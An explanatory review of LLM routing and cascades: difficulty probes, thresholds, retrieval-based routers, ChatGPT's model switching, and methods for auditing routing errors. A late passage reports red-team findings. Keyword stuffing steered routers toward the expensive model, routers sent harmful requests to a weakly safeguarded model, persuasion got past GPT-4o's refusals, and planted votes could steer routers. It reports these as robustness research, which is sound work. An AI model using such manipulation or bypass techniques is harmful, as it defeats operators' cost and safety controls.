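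The GSM8K store still somewhat predicted the small model's failures, with an AUROC of 0.607. At the researchers' assumed prices, a system that used it to escalate 56% of queries would cost 6.8 units per query, compared with 12 for always calling the large model. Building the store cost 3,300 units, which the system would recover after about 635 queries.

Neither test covers a store that has nothing similar to the new question. However, the researchers twice accidentally embedded the stored questions with one model and the new ones with another. The average similarity fell almost to zero, and in one case the AUROC fell below 0.5. A system can watch for such a drop in similarity, but this check would probably miss a new family of questions that closely resembles an old one in topic, as GSM8K resembles the mathematics in MMLU.

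### Recognising a dataset and predicting an answer

A router can get a good AUROC without distinguishing between any two questions in the same dataset. Suppose a small model gets 90 of 100 trivia questions right and 30 of 100 mathematics problems. A router scores every trivia question 0.9 and every mathematics problem 0.3. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 200 queries is 0.81, but within each dataset the AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the router then receives 100 legal questions that look like trivia, of which the small model can answer 40. It scores them all 0.9, so the system keeps the small model's answers, 60 of which are wrong.

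The router in this example relies on which dataset a query resembles and how the model did on that dataset. A company whose queries next month look like last month's can rely on this without losing anything. It is a shortcut only if someone takes the result as evidence that the router can identify which questions the model can answer. Researchers can check whether it can by calculating the AUROC separately within each dataset, or by comparing the router with a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. Neighbour voting beat this rule by 0.007 on RouterBench and 0.009 on SPROUT, so it learned a little about individual queries.

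According to Pishehvar and colleagues, learned routers fail because a text embedding finds questions that look like the new one, while a router needs questions on which the same model fails in the same way. These two sets of questions overlap when the wording shows how hard a question is, as in the arithmetic problems, or when each dataset has its own best model, as in familiar routing tests.

A router finds better neighbours using Qwen's activations, but Qwen isn't one of the candidate models on either benchmark. The failures Torti and colleagues found on new families therefore aren't evidence that the candidates lack self-knowledge.

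## What makes routers hold up better on unfamiliar queries?

Torti and colleagues improved routing on unfamiliar datasets by using the activations of a model that wasn't one of the candidates. Other researchers have used the small model's own activations or found better ways to use a record of past queries. Each method depends on new queries resembling the old ones in some particular way, and the tests vary a lot in how much the new queries differ from the old ones in that respect.

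### Reading the small model's activations

ProbeDirichlet, the router by Wu and colleagues, turns the small model's activations into a score in three steps:

1. The small model reads the query. At each layer, the software averages the activations over all the query's tokens, which gives one list of numbers per layer.
2. The software combines these lists into one, using a weight for each layer. The weights add up to 1.
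3. A linear classifier turns the combined list into a score.

Wu and colleagues vary the layer weights during training because a classifier with ordinary learned weights could come to rely on one or two layers that happened to be useful on the training data. The router learns a number β for each layer, and at each training step it draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. A layer's average weight is its β divided by the sum of all the βs. With three layers and βs of 2, 3 and 5, one draw might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, but the averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After training, the router always uses the averages.

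On familiar benchmarks, using all the layers mattered far more than how the router weighted them. A probe on the last layer alone had an average AUROC of 0.539, a plain average of all the layers reached 0.680, and random Dirichlet weights reached 0.687. The difference between the last two comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't include unfamiliar benchmarks, where the random weights are supposed to help.

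Wu and colleagues trained the router on 4,000 queries each from Alpaca (general instructions), Big-Math and the MMLU exam, with Llama 3.1 8B as the small model. For each type of query, they then tested the router on a benchmark absent from training. The table compares the router's AUROC with that of a classifier that uses a text embedding.

| Type of query | Familiar benchmark | Probe | Embedding | Unfamiliar benchmark | Probe | Embedding |
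|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Alpaca | 0.720 | 0.673 | Magpie | 0.741 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | Big-Math | 0.662 | 0.562 | MATH | 0.739 | 0.570 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.679 | 0.549 | MMLU-Pro | 0.612 | 0.513 |
| Published average | | 0.687 | 0.595 | | 0.655 | 0.552 |

The published average for unfamiliar data counts MMLU-Pro four times, once for each of its subject groups. If each benchmark counts once, the probe averages 0.697 on unfamiliar data, no lower than on familiar data, and only the knowledge questions are harder to predict.

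An AUROC of 0.655 is still weak. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a router with this AUROC that catches 80% of the small model's failures would also escalate about 61% of the queries the small model would have got right. The embedding classifier would escalate 74% of them, and random escalation 80%.

Wu and colleagues' own measure for designers who need high accuracy leads to a similar conclusion. It covers the part of the cost-accuracy curve where the system recovers 85% to 95% of the accuracy gap between Llama and the large model, GPT-5. In that range, the system with the probe sent an average of 84.6% of unfamiliar queries to GPT-5, while random escalation would need to send about 90%.

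The probe beat the embedding classifier with other small models too. On unfamiliar queries it scored 0.594 with Qwen2.5 0.5B, 0.671 with the 3B version and 0.662 with the 7B version, while the embedding classifier stayed near 0.55.

### Training on several kinds of query

Each unfamiliar benchmark in that test was related to some of the training data. Wu and colleagues also trained the probe on fewer kinds of query, which shows how the probe performs when a whole kind is missing from training.

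| Test benchmark | Trained on Alpaca | Trained on Alpaca and Big-Math | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Big-Math | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| MATH | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| MMLU | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

A probe trained only on general instructions did no better than guessing on exam questions, even though it used the same activations as the successful probe. Adding mathematics to its training data fixed its performance on mathematics but left it near chance on exam questions.

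Wu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a shared signal of difficulty, because adding a new kind of query didn't damage the results on the old ones. I think the results in the table are evidence against this, since a probe that had learned a shared signal from Alpaca would have worked on MMLU, and it didn't. More likely, the activations contain separate signals for separate kinds of question, and a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can learn each one without disturbing the others. The 0.580 on MATH is a small exception, and the predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained showed a larger one on school mathematics. Neither result helps a designer much with kinds of query that the training data doesn't cover.

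The labels also limit what the scores mean. For general instructions, GPT-5 grades its own answer and the small model's, and the small model succeeds if its grade is at least as high. The probe therefore predicts whether the small model can match GPT-5, which is closer to the benefit of escalating than to self-knowledge. Some labels are probably wrong as well. Wu and colleagues' example of a query that defeats both models is an exam question about a biome with cold winters and pine forests. Both models chose taiga, the textbook answer, but the answer key lists deciduous forest.

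### Setting thresholds before the queries arrive

A score that ranks unfamiliar queries well still needs a threshold. Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, tested whether a designer can fix one without any data from the new task. They used eight small models, two large ones and 14 datasets. They held out each dataset in turn and built a calibration set from the other 13:

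1. They computed the small model's confidence on every query in the 13 datasets.
2. They sorted the queries into 30 bins by confidence and sampled 10% of each bin, so the smaller set kept the same spread of scores.
3. For each share of queries they might want to escalate, they read off the threshold that would produce it on this set, and applied it to the held-out dataset.

If 30% of the calibration queries have a confidence below 0.62, for instance, the threshold for escalating 30% is 0.62.

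They ran this with perplexity, which averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and with a hidden-state probe trained on the 13 other datasets. Both scores had worked well in their earlier comparison. The resulting curves, which plot accuracy against the share of queries escalated, closely matched those from the held-out dataset itself. Their explanation is that the spread of confidence scores depends on the small model and the method, and hardly at all on the dataset.

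This helps someone with a fixed budget, because the share of queries sent to the large model stays close to the plan. But some of the match between the curves may be automatic, because changing the threshold moves a system along its cost-accuracy curve without shifting the curve. Only a gap between the planned and actual shares could show up as a mismatch, and the size of any such gap is hard to judge from plotted curves.

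A threshold can keep the same share of a small model's answers on two datasets but let through very different numbers of errors. Suppose two new datasets of 1,000 queries each produce the same spread of scores, and the threshold keeps 700 answers from each. If the small model gets 90% of the kept answers right on one dataset and 50% on the other, users receive 70 wrong answers from the first and 350 from the second. The designer can't detect this difference from a score whose distribution is the same on easy and hard datasets. To promise a maximum loss of accuracy, like the one in the CalibSFT tests, the designer would still need graded answers from the new dataset.

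Here too, the pool still contained datasets similar to the held-out ones. It had three other sets of mathematics problems when Chuang and colleagues held out AQuA, and several commonsense sets when they held out HellaSwag. The choice of score is a further risk. Perplexity was one of Chuang and colleagues' three best methods, but scores based on token probabilities did little better than guessing in Wu and colleagues' tests.

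### Giving closer queries more weight

The remaining remedies keep a record of how each candidate model did on past queries. In neighbour voting, the 100 nearest past queries all count equally, however far away they are. A related kind of router groups past queries into clusters and uses only the results of the nearest cluster. Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025), in *ProxRouter*, change the weights in both:

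*weight of item i ∝ prior(i) × e^(−distance(i) / τ).*

An item is a past query or a cluster of past queries. In the tests, 1/τ was 20, so a neighbour at a distance of 0.10 counts e³ ≈ 20 times as much as one at 0.25. All past queries have the same prior. A cluster's prior is its number of queries divided by their spread, because a large, compact cluster gives a steadier estimate.

Suppose two clusters have the same prior and lie at distances of 0.40 and 0.45 from a new query. The standard router would use only the nearer one, while ProxRouter gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A familiar query is usually close to one cluster and far from the rest, so that cluster still gets nearly all the weight. An unfamiliar query lies at a similar distance from many clusters, so the estimate becomes an average over them. This makes the estimate more conservative without a separate step to detect unfamiliar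 queries. Family weighting, which Torti and colleagues tried, has much the same effect.

The test used 14 models and ten datasets, with some tasks missing from the record. The figures are average accuracy on those missing tasks over a range of budgets.

| Missing tasks | Router type | Standard | ProxRouter | Record includes the tasks | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, MedQA | Clusters | 70.7% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 55% |
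| LogiQA, CommonsenseQA, part of BIG-Bench Hard | Clusters | 63.4% | 66.2% | 67.3% | 72% |
| GSM8K, SVAMP (mathematics) | Neighbours | 38.6% | 46.6% | 60.8% | 36% |

Accuracy on familiar tasks hardly changed. It rose by 0.2 and 0.6 points with clusters and fell by 0.6 with neighbours.

Weighting neighbours by distance recovered the smallest share of the loss where the loss was largest. The mathematics test was also less demanding than the other two, because the record still contained about 25 mathematics problems. When 100 neighbours vote equally, those 25 can't outvote the rest, but weighting by distance gives them more influence. If the record contained no mathematics, there would be no nearby problems to weight more heavily.

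In published results, DeepSeek-math-7B, a small specialised model, solved 77% of GSM8K math problems, while Llama 3.3 70B, the most expensive model in the pool, solved 41%. But DeepSeek-math got only 35% on HellaSwag and 24% on MedQA. If a router's performance records include no math, DeepSeek-math looks like one of the worst models available, and no reweighting of those records can correct this.

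Patel and colleagues measure this by comparing the five best models for each missing task with the five best for each familiar task. If two lists of five share two models, they contain eight different models in total, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. The overlap was lowest for mathematics. Patel and colleagues suggest retraining a router when the overlap falls below a set level. But calculating the overlap requires running the candidate models on a sample of the new queries and grading the answers, which already gives the designer the data the router was missing.

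### How much history a router needs

Such records are expensive to build, but Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru (2026) report in *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* that a router can work with as little as 1% of the historical data. Their ContextualRouter finds similar past queries and uses a small attention mechanism to weight them. Designers can add or remove candidate models without retraining it. On five benchmarks, it matched other routers that can take on new models, but simply averaging past performance on similar queries did as well or better.

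One per cent of RouterBench is about 350 prompts, or about 50 for each of its seven families. That could plausibly be enough if neighbour voting works mostly by identifying which dataset a prompt comes from, as Torti and colleagues found. Estimating a few averages per family takes far less data than learning which individual questions a model can answer.

Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe their routers as generalising to unseen queries, but a query can be unseen while its dataset is well represented in the record. Neighbour voting lost its lead on two of the same five benchmarks when Torti and colleagues removed a whole family. Retrieval from a small record seems to be an efficient way to cover known kinds of query and add new models, but it doesn't make up for a missing family.

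### Matching by required ability

If two queries can look alike and need different abilities, a router could compare the abilities directly. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Memorization*, do this in a system called DecoR. A fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters describes each query by the skills it needs, the fields of knowledge it draws on, and one of four levels of difficulty. DecoR has a log of past queries with the same descriptions and handles a new query in four steps:

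1. It scores each past query by its overlap with the new one in skills, plus its overlap in knowledge. Each overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items on the two lists. If the past query is easier than the new one, the score drops by a quarter for each level of difference. Past queries below a threshold of 0.5 drop out.
2. An embedding of the text and the description together picks the three closest of the remaining queries.
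3. A second small model judges which of the three, if any, really represent the new query.
4. DecoR averages each candidate's accuracy and cost on those queries and picks the best balance. If no past query survives, it sends the new one to a fixed default model.

Suppose a new problem needs mathematics, arithmetic and logical inference. A past problem in the same field of knowledge needed only mathematics and arithmetic, and was one level easier. The score is (2/3 + 1) × 0.75 = 1.25, well above the threshold.

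The final choice rests on three past queries at most. If several models solved all of them, the cheapest wins.

In one of the paper's examples, the new query is a word problem about a worm eating the fish in an aquarium, and the matches are two problems about fish and one about a box of chocolates. Lv and colleagues present this as matching by ability across different scenarios. But two of the three matches are also about fish, so an ordinary text embedding might have found those two as well.

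CodaSet, the dataset built to test the system, has a familiar part covering MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and IFEval (following precise instructions), and an unfamiliar part covering MATH-500, MBPP and MT Bench. Removing the ability descriptions lowered accuracy on the familiar part by 3.6 to 5.3 points, so they clearly help there. The comparison did not include the unfamiliar part, so the claim that the descriptions also help on unfamiliar queries rests on the performance of the whole system.

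### Defaulting to a strong model

On CodaSet's unfamiliar part, much of DecoR's performance comes from its default model. Costs in the table are multiples of the cheapest model's cost.

| Policy | Familiar accuracy | Familiar cost | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma-3 12B, the cheapest | 82.8% | 1.0 | 81.4% | 1.0 |
| Neighbour voting | 86.6% | 2.0 | 81.5% | 1.4 |
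| DecoR, gpt-oss-120b as default | 89.1% | 1.9 | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| DecoR, DeepSeek-V3.1 as default | 89.4% | 2.1 | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| Always DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.7% | 5.2 | 87.6% | 7.1 |
| Always Qwen3-235B | 90.6% | 5.0 | 87.8% | 6.4 |

On unfamiliar queries, DecoR with DeepSeek as its default cost 30% less than always using DeepSeek and was 1.1 points less accurate. It was 5 points more accurate than neighbour voting but cost about 3.6 times as much.

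Comparing DecoR with random escalation is a stricter test. A designer who looked only at the familiar results could pick Gemma-3 12B as the cheapest model and Qwen3-235B as the best, then split queries between them at random. At DecoR's cost, that mixture would score 85.0% on the familiar part and 86.2% on the unfamiliar part, and DecoR's lead over it falls from 4.4 points to 0.3. This may be slightly unfair to DecoR, because the published score for choosing a model at random is about two points below the average of the eight models, which suggests that the routers' scores aren't fully comparable with the single models'. Even so, most of DecoR's skill at choosing models seems to disappear on unfamiliar queries, and its answers stay good because of the money spent on the default.

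The two versions of DecoR differ only in their default model, so the difference in their costs gives a rough estimate of how often they used it. This estimate assumes that queries sent to the default model cost about as much as the others in the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | In the log? | Share sent to the default | DecoR with DeepSeek | DeepSeek alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | under 10% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
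| MMLU-Pro | Yes | about 10% | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Yes | near 0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| IFEval | Yes, 130 queries | about 80% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| MATH-500 | No | about 45% | 85.5% | 89.9% |
| MBPP | No | nearly 90% | 76.7% | 75.7% |
| MT Bench | No | about 80% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

DecoR detected unfamiliar queries well on MBPP and MT Bench. It had also seen IFEval-style prompts before, but its log held only 130 of them, so it treated most new ones as unfamiliar. In the paper's example, it sent a request for a funny post about an Argentinian restaurant to the default because no past query involved Argentinian food, even though it had rated the task near the bottom of its difficulty scale.

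DecoR's big loss was on MATH-500, where it scored 4.4 points below its default. More than half of these competition problems matched entries in the log, which contained thousands of GSM8K word problems. If the whole loss fell on the matched problems, DecoR's accuracy on them was about eight points lower than DeepSeek's would have been. Gemma-3 12B is right on 94.5% of GSM8K and 75.7% of MATH-500, so evidence from the easier set makes cheap models look good enough for the harder one. The difficulty levels should prevent this, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model has to assign them from the question alone.

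Choosing a router's default model means predicting how well models will do on unfamiliar queries. On familiar queries, gpt-oss-120b was only one point less accurate than DeepSeek and cost about half as much. On unfamiliar queries it was 2.6 points less accurate, and DecoR with gpt-oss as its default did worse than gpt-oss alone.

Sending unfamiliar queries to the large model by default costs more as their share of traffic rises. If a router normally sends 30% of queries to a large model at 20 cents each and the rest to a small model at 1 cent each, the average cost is 6.7 cents per query. If 10% of traffic is unfamiliar and goes straight to the large model, while the rest is routed as usual, the average rises to 8.0 cents. If half the traffic is unfamiliar, the average is 13.4 cents, about twice the original.

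### What each remedy assumes about future queries

| Remedy | What has to be true of new queries | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on several kinds of query | The training mix includes their kind | The score falls to chance |
| Threshold fixed in advance | They produce the same spread of scores | The call rate drifts from the plan |
| Weighting by closeness | The models that do well on nearby queries also do well on them | Specialist models stay hidden |
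| Retrieval from a small record | Their dataset, or a close relative, is in the record | The router votes with the wrong neighbours |
| Matching by ability | Past queries needed the same skills at the same difficulty | Hard queries go to cheap models |
| Defaulting to a strong model | The system can recognise them, and the default is good at them | The system wastes money or misses hard queries |

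No study has tested all six on the same queries, so we can't rank them by their published gains. Their assumptions differ in how a designer can check them. For the assumption about the spread of scores, a few hundred ungraded queries would show whether the call rate has drifted. The other assumptions are about which models succeed on the new queries, so checking them requires graded answers. BARP and ACRouter learn from feedback during use, so they assume less about future queries, but they need a reliable way to grade answers as they arrive.

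## What have routers and search decisions shown in real use?

There is little public evidence of how routers perform in everyday use. OpenAI published dated notes on the one in ChatGPT, but they don't show how often it chose well.

### Automatic model choice in ChatGPT

OpenAI made a router the default in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between a fast model that answered most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. It based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

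OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses people preferred, and measured correctness. Only the last signal directly reflects whether a model was right, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured correctness or how much weight it gave it. A user who switches to the reasoning model may have spotted an error or just disliked the reply. Many users can't spot errors because they asked about something they didn't know. The router's listed inputs also describe the request, not the fast model's uncertainty, so even good routing choices would be weak evidence that the model knows what it knows.

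GPT-5's router failed on its first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the day, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". He promised to change the "decision boundary", in effect the threshold, and to show more clearly which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the same explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance, many people blamed the router, and many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. An outage like this is easy to notice because it affects many answers at once, but a working router that sent one hard question in ten to the wrong model wouldn't cause the same outcry.

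OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record what happened next.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI ends automatic switching to reasoning for users on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan |
| 17 March 2026 | For subscribers to the dearer plans, Auto becomes a setting inside the model menu |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro users decide in their settings whether the fast option, Instant, may switch to more reasoning |
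| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI ends this switching for Plus and Pro users, except for safety |

OpenAI said it made the December change to "maximize choice", but press accounts gave other reasons. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives cost-cutting as the reason, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes the change to users' expectation that faster means better. A second-hand summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that the number of daily users suffered. OpenAI's notes don't contain these figures, so they warrant caution.

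If the summary is right, the router's problem was how long help took rather than how well it predicted failure. The rule for deciding when help is worthwhile counts the user's waiting time against it. A router could correctly predict that the reasoning model would give a better answer and still drive away people who wanted a quick one. OpenAI provided some first-hand support for this in January 2026, when it shortened the standard thinking time of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. This evidence doesn't show how well the router recognised hard questions.

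OpenAI also used the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and it began sending them to Instant when the user had chosen Auto or a non-reasoning model. The best destination changed because Instant had caught up with the reasoning model, not because the conversations had become easier.

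### How the choice works now

At the end of October 2026, most ChatGPT users choose for themselves how much the model thinks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider whose levels from Instant to Extra High all use GPT-6 Sol, while the top level, Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users can press a Think button for harder questions.

ChatGPT still chooses models or reasoning automatically in some cases. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, a setting called "Higher intelligence" lets ChatGPT add reasoning by itself while Instant is selected. In workspaces for large organisations and universities, Instant no longer does this unless the workspace has specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Older models in those workspaces may still switch automatically for safety or for personal finance features.

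Part of the decision has also moved inside the models. OpenAI wrote at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to combine fast and reasoning abilities in a single model, and in November 2025 it gave GPT-5.1 Instant the ability to reason lightly on harder questions. When a model decides how long to think, as when a trained search agent decides whether to search, outsiders have no separate score to compare with its mistakes.

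Outsiders would also have struggled to measure the old router. According to an OpenAI help page in June 2026, ChatGPT might not show that Instant had passed a request to the reasoning model if the reasoning was brief. ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to the question, such as a user reaching a usage limit. A user who got a poor answer therefore couldn't always tell whether the router had misjudged the question, the reasoning model had failed on it, or a usage limit had caused a change of model.

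### When ChatGPT looks something up

Even less has been published about ChatGPT's search decisions. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in May 2026, it listed "when ChatGPT decides to search the web" among the improvements. It did not report how often ChatGPT searched before or after, or how many searches changed the answer. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that after an update let ChatGPT run several searches for difficult questions, an unnecessary chain of reasoning sometimes appeared for simple queries.

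Fast answers, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, is the feature closest to a knowledge score with a threshold. ChatGPT replies faster if the question doesn't call for a personalised response and it "has a high-confidence answer ready". OpenAI doesn't explain where the confidence comes from. If the answers are prepared in advance, as the wording suggests, the confidence may describe a stored answer to a common question and not the model's own knowledge. One of OpenAI's example questions is which football team has won the most Super Bowls, and a single game can change the answer. A confidence threshold wouldn't catch an outdated answer of this kind, as the tests of models on changing facts showed.

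The new version of ChatGPT's voice mode combines the search and routing decisions. According to OpenAI, voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and difficult questions since September 2026. ChatGPT decides when to use one of these models, and the user chooses which one.

Experiments with the same companies' models don't show how often their products search in real use. Sah and colleagues measured when their own software would search, given GPT-5.5's stated confidence. ChatGPT has different instructions, tools and users, so its search rate could be much higher or lower.

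### Routers on everyday requests

Researchers can test a router from outside by sending it queries and recording which model it picks. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) did this with three of the RouteLLM routers trained on human votes and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

The queries were mostly easy, to test whether routers respond to difficulty or to the type of task. They included 540 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, 50 simple coding requests such as sorting a list of three numbers, 50 sums, 1,000 school word problems, and translation requests from real conversations. The set also included MT Bench, with its separate categories, and 50 harmful requests. For the RouteLLM routers, the large model was GPT-4o and the small one was Llama 3 8B or Mistral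 7B. One Bedrock router chose between two sizes of Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and a Claude Sonnet model. The table gives the share of queries that each router sent to its large model.

| Queries | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Fine-tuned language model | Bedrock, Llama | Bedrock, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy LeetCode problems | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 7% |
| Simple code | 100% | 100% | 92% | 32% | 30% |
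| Simple sums | 100% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 64% |
| Translation | 100% | 94% | 98% | 65% | 80% |
| MT Bench mathematics | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| MT Bench coding | 75% | 75% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| MT Bench writing | 20% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Harmful requests | 4% | 8% | 48% | 69% | 10% |

The three RouteLLM routers sent almost every sum and simple coding request to GPT-4o. Kassem and colleagues write in their abstract that the BERT router sent all coding and mathematics queries there, but the share it sent ranged from 75% to 100% across the five sets. All three routers sent GPT-4o a larger share of the simple coding requests than of MT Bench's coding questions, which are usually harder. The gap for any one router could be partly chance, since MT Bench has only 20 questions per category, but a router that tracked difficulty would have sent a larger share of the harder questions.

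There may also be no threshold at which a score separates easy queries from hard ones. On MT Bench, the share of mathematics questions going to GPT-4o fell from 100% to 0% as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8. The scores for those 20 questions must therefore lie close together, and a designer who raised the threshold to save money on easy sums would also send the hard problems and the role-play questions to the small model.

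The words in a query affected routing more than the task did. Adding words related to mathematics or programming to writing, science and role-play requests that had gone to the small model flipped 98% of the decisions to the large model on average. Anyone who discovered this could use it to get the more expensive model. The result also fits Torti and colleagues' finding that routers tested on benchmarks mainly recognised which dataset a query came from. These routers seem to recognise a subject and choose the model that was best for it on average.

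Both Bedrock routers sent most of the easy programming to the small model and most of the writing to the large one, the reverse of what the matrix factorisation router did. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the Bedrock routers have the same limitations as the open ones. This is fair for the sums, which went to the large model more often than the LeetCode problems did, although sums are normally easier. But it is too strong for code, where the small models may well have been good enough.

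The test records where the queries went but not whether the answers were right, so some of the calls that look wasted may have been needed. Kassem and colleagues define a simple query as one that the small model answers as well as the large one, but they don't publish the small models' scores. One of their sums is 77 − 27 − 48 − 39 − 61, which Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, could easily get wrong. The models are also old by now, and Amazon may have changed its routers since.

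The results for harmful requests are clearer. Mistral 7B complied with all the harmful requests in the test. GPT-4o refused the plain ones and those with a string of nonsense characters added to confuse it, but complied with 60% of those that used persuasion. The matrix factorisation router sent 96% of the plain requests to Mistral 7B, the model with the weaker safeguards. Of these 48 requests, 45 closely resembled examples in the router's training data, which led the researchers to warn that someone could plant votes to steer a router. A score that predicts which answer people will prefer isn't designed to route harmful requests safely, and OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety in ChatGPT after it stopped switching models based on difficulty.

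### Why operators see few of their own mistakes

An outside tester can send the same query to both models, but in normal operation the system calls only the models it has chosen, so the operator never sees the answer that would reveal a wrong choice.

| | Query stays with the small model | Query goes to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Operator sees the small model's answer | Operator sees the large model's answer |
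| Cascade | Operator sees the small model's answer | Operator sees both answers |

A cascade's log shows which escalations were useful, because it contains both models' answers to the escalated queries. But neither cascades nor routers record what the large model would have written for queries that stayed with the small model. Users get the small model's wrong answers on these queries. Research on realistic workloads collects the missing answers in advance, as Kotte did for photo searches and Zhou and colleagues did for CodeRouterBench.

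User complaints only partly make up for the missing answers. Users notice slow replies, refusals and code that doesn't run, but they're less likely to notice a wrong date in a fluent paragraph, so operators are less likely to hear about errors that are hard to spot.

A router that learns from its own logs can become more confident in choices that nobody has tested. Suppose it starts by sending all pension questions to the small model, and users rarely complain. The log fills with pension questions that seem to have gone well but contains no large-model answers for comparison, so more of this data only reinforces the original choice.

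### Running both models on a random sample

To remedy this, the operator also runs the large model on a random sample of the queries routed to the small one. Users still get the small model's answer, and the operator later compares the two models' answers.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries a day and keeps 7,000 with the small model. Running the large model on a random 5% of these gives 350 comparisons. If the small model was wrong and the large one right in 35 of them, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of

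*√(0.10 × 0.90 / 350) = 0.016,*

or about 1.6 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which means somewhere between about 480 and 920 avoidable wrong answers a day. At 1 cent for a small-model answer and 20 cents for a large one, the 350 extra calls cost $70, on top of a normal bill of $670. A week of sampling gives 2,450 comparisons and cuts the standard error to 0.6 points.

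The sample has to be random. If the operator checks only queries with low scores, or only those that led to complaints, the result shows nothing about confident mistakes.

Checking the 3,000 escalated queries is cheaper. Running the small model on a random 5% of them takes 150 calls, costs $1.50, and gives an estimate of how many of the expensive calls were unnecessary. An operator can test search decisions the same way, by answering a random sample of questions both with and without a search, whatever the system decided.

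The extra answers still need grading. When two answers differ, someone has to work out which is right, and when both models make the same mistake there is no difference to notice. Automatic graders add errors that the ±1.6 points leave out. If a grader misjudges 5% of the pairs in either direction, a true rate of 10% looks like

*0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%.*

A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the extra four points stay however many pairs the grader judges.

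The method also misses high error rates in small groups. Suppose 20 of the 7,000 queries are about the tax rules of one small country, and the small model gets 12 of them wrong. A 5% sample contains one of these queries on an average day and none on 36% of days. The 12 errors add less than 0.2 points to the overall error rate, far below the standard error, so the daily figure looks normal. Collecting 50 comparisons from the group would take about seven weeks, and the operator would have to know which queries belong to it.

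An operator who can recognise the group can run the large model on all 20 queries for $4 a day. The obvious questions to sample more heavily are those unlike any on record, but this misses new kinds of question that look like familiar ones.
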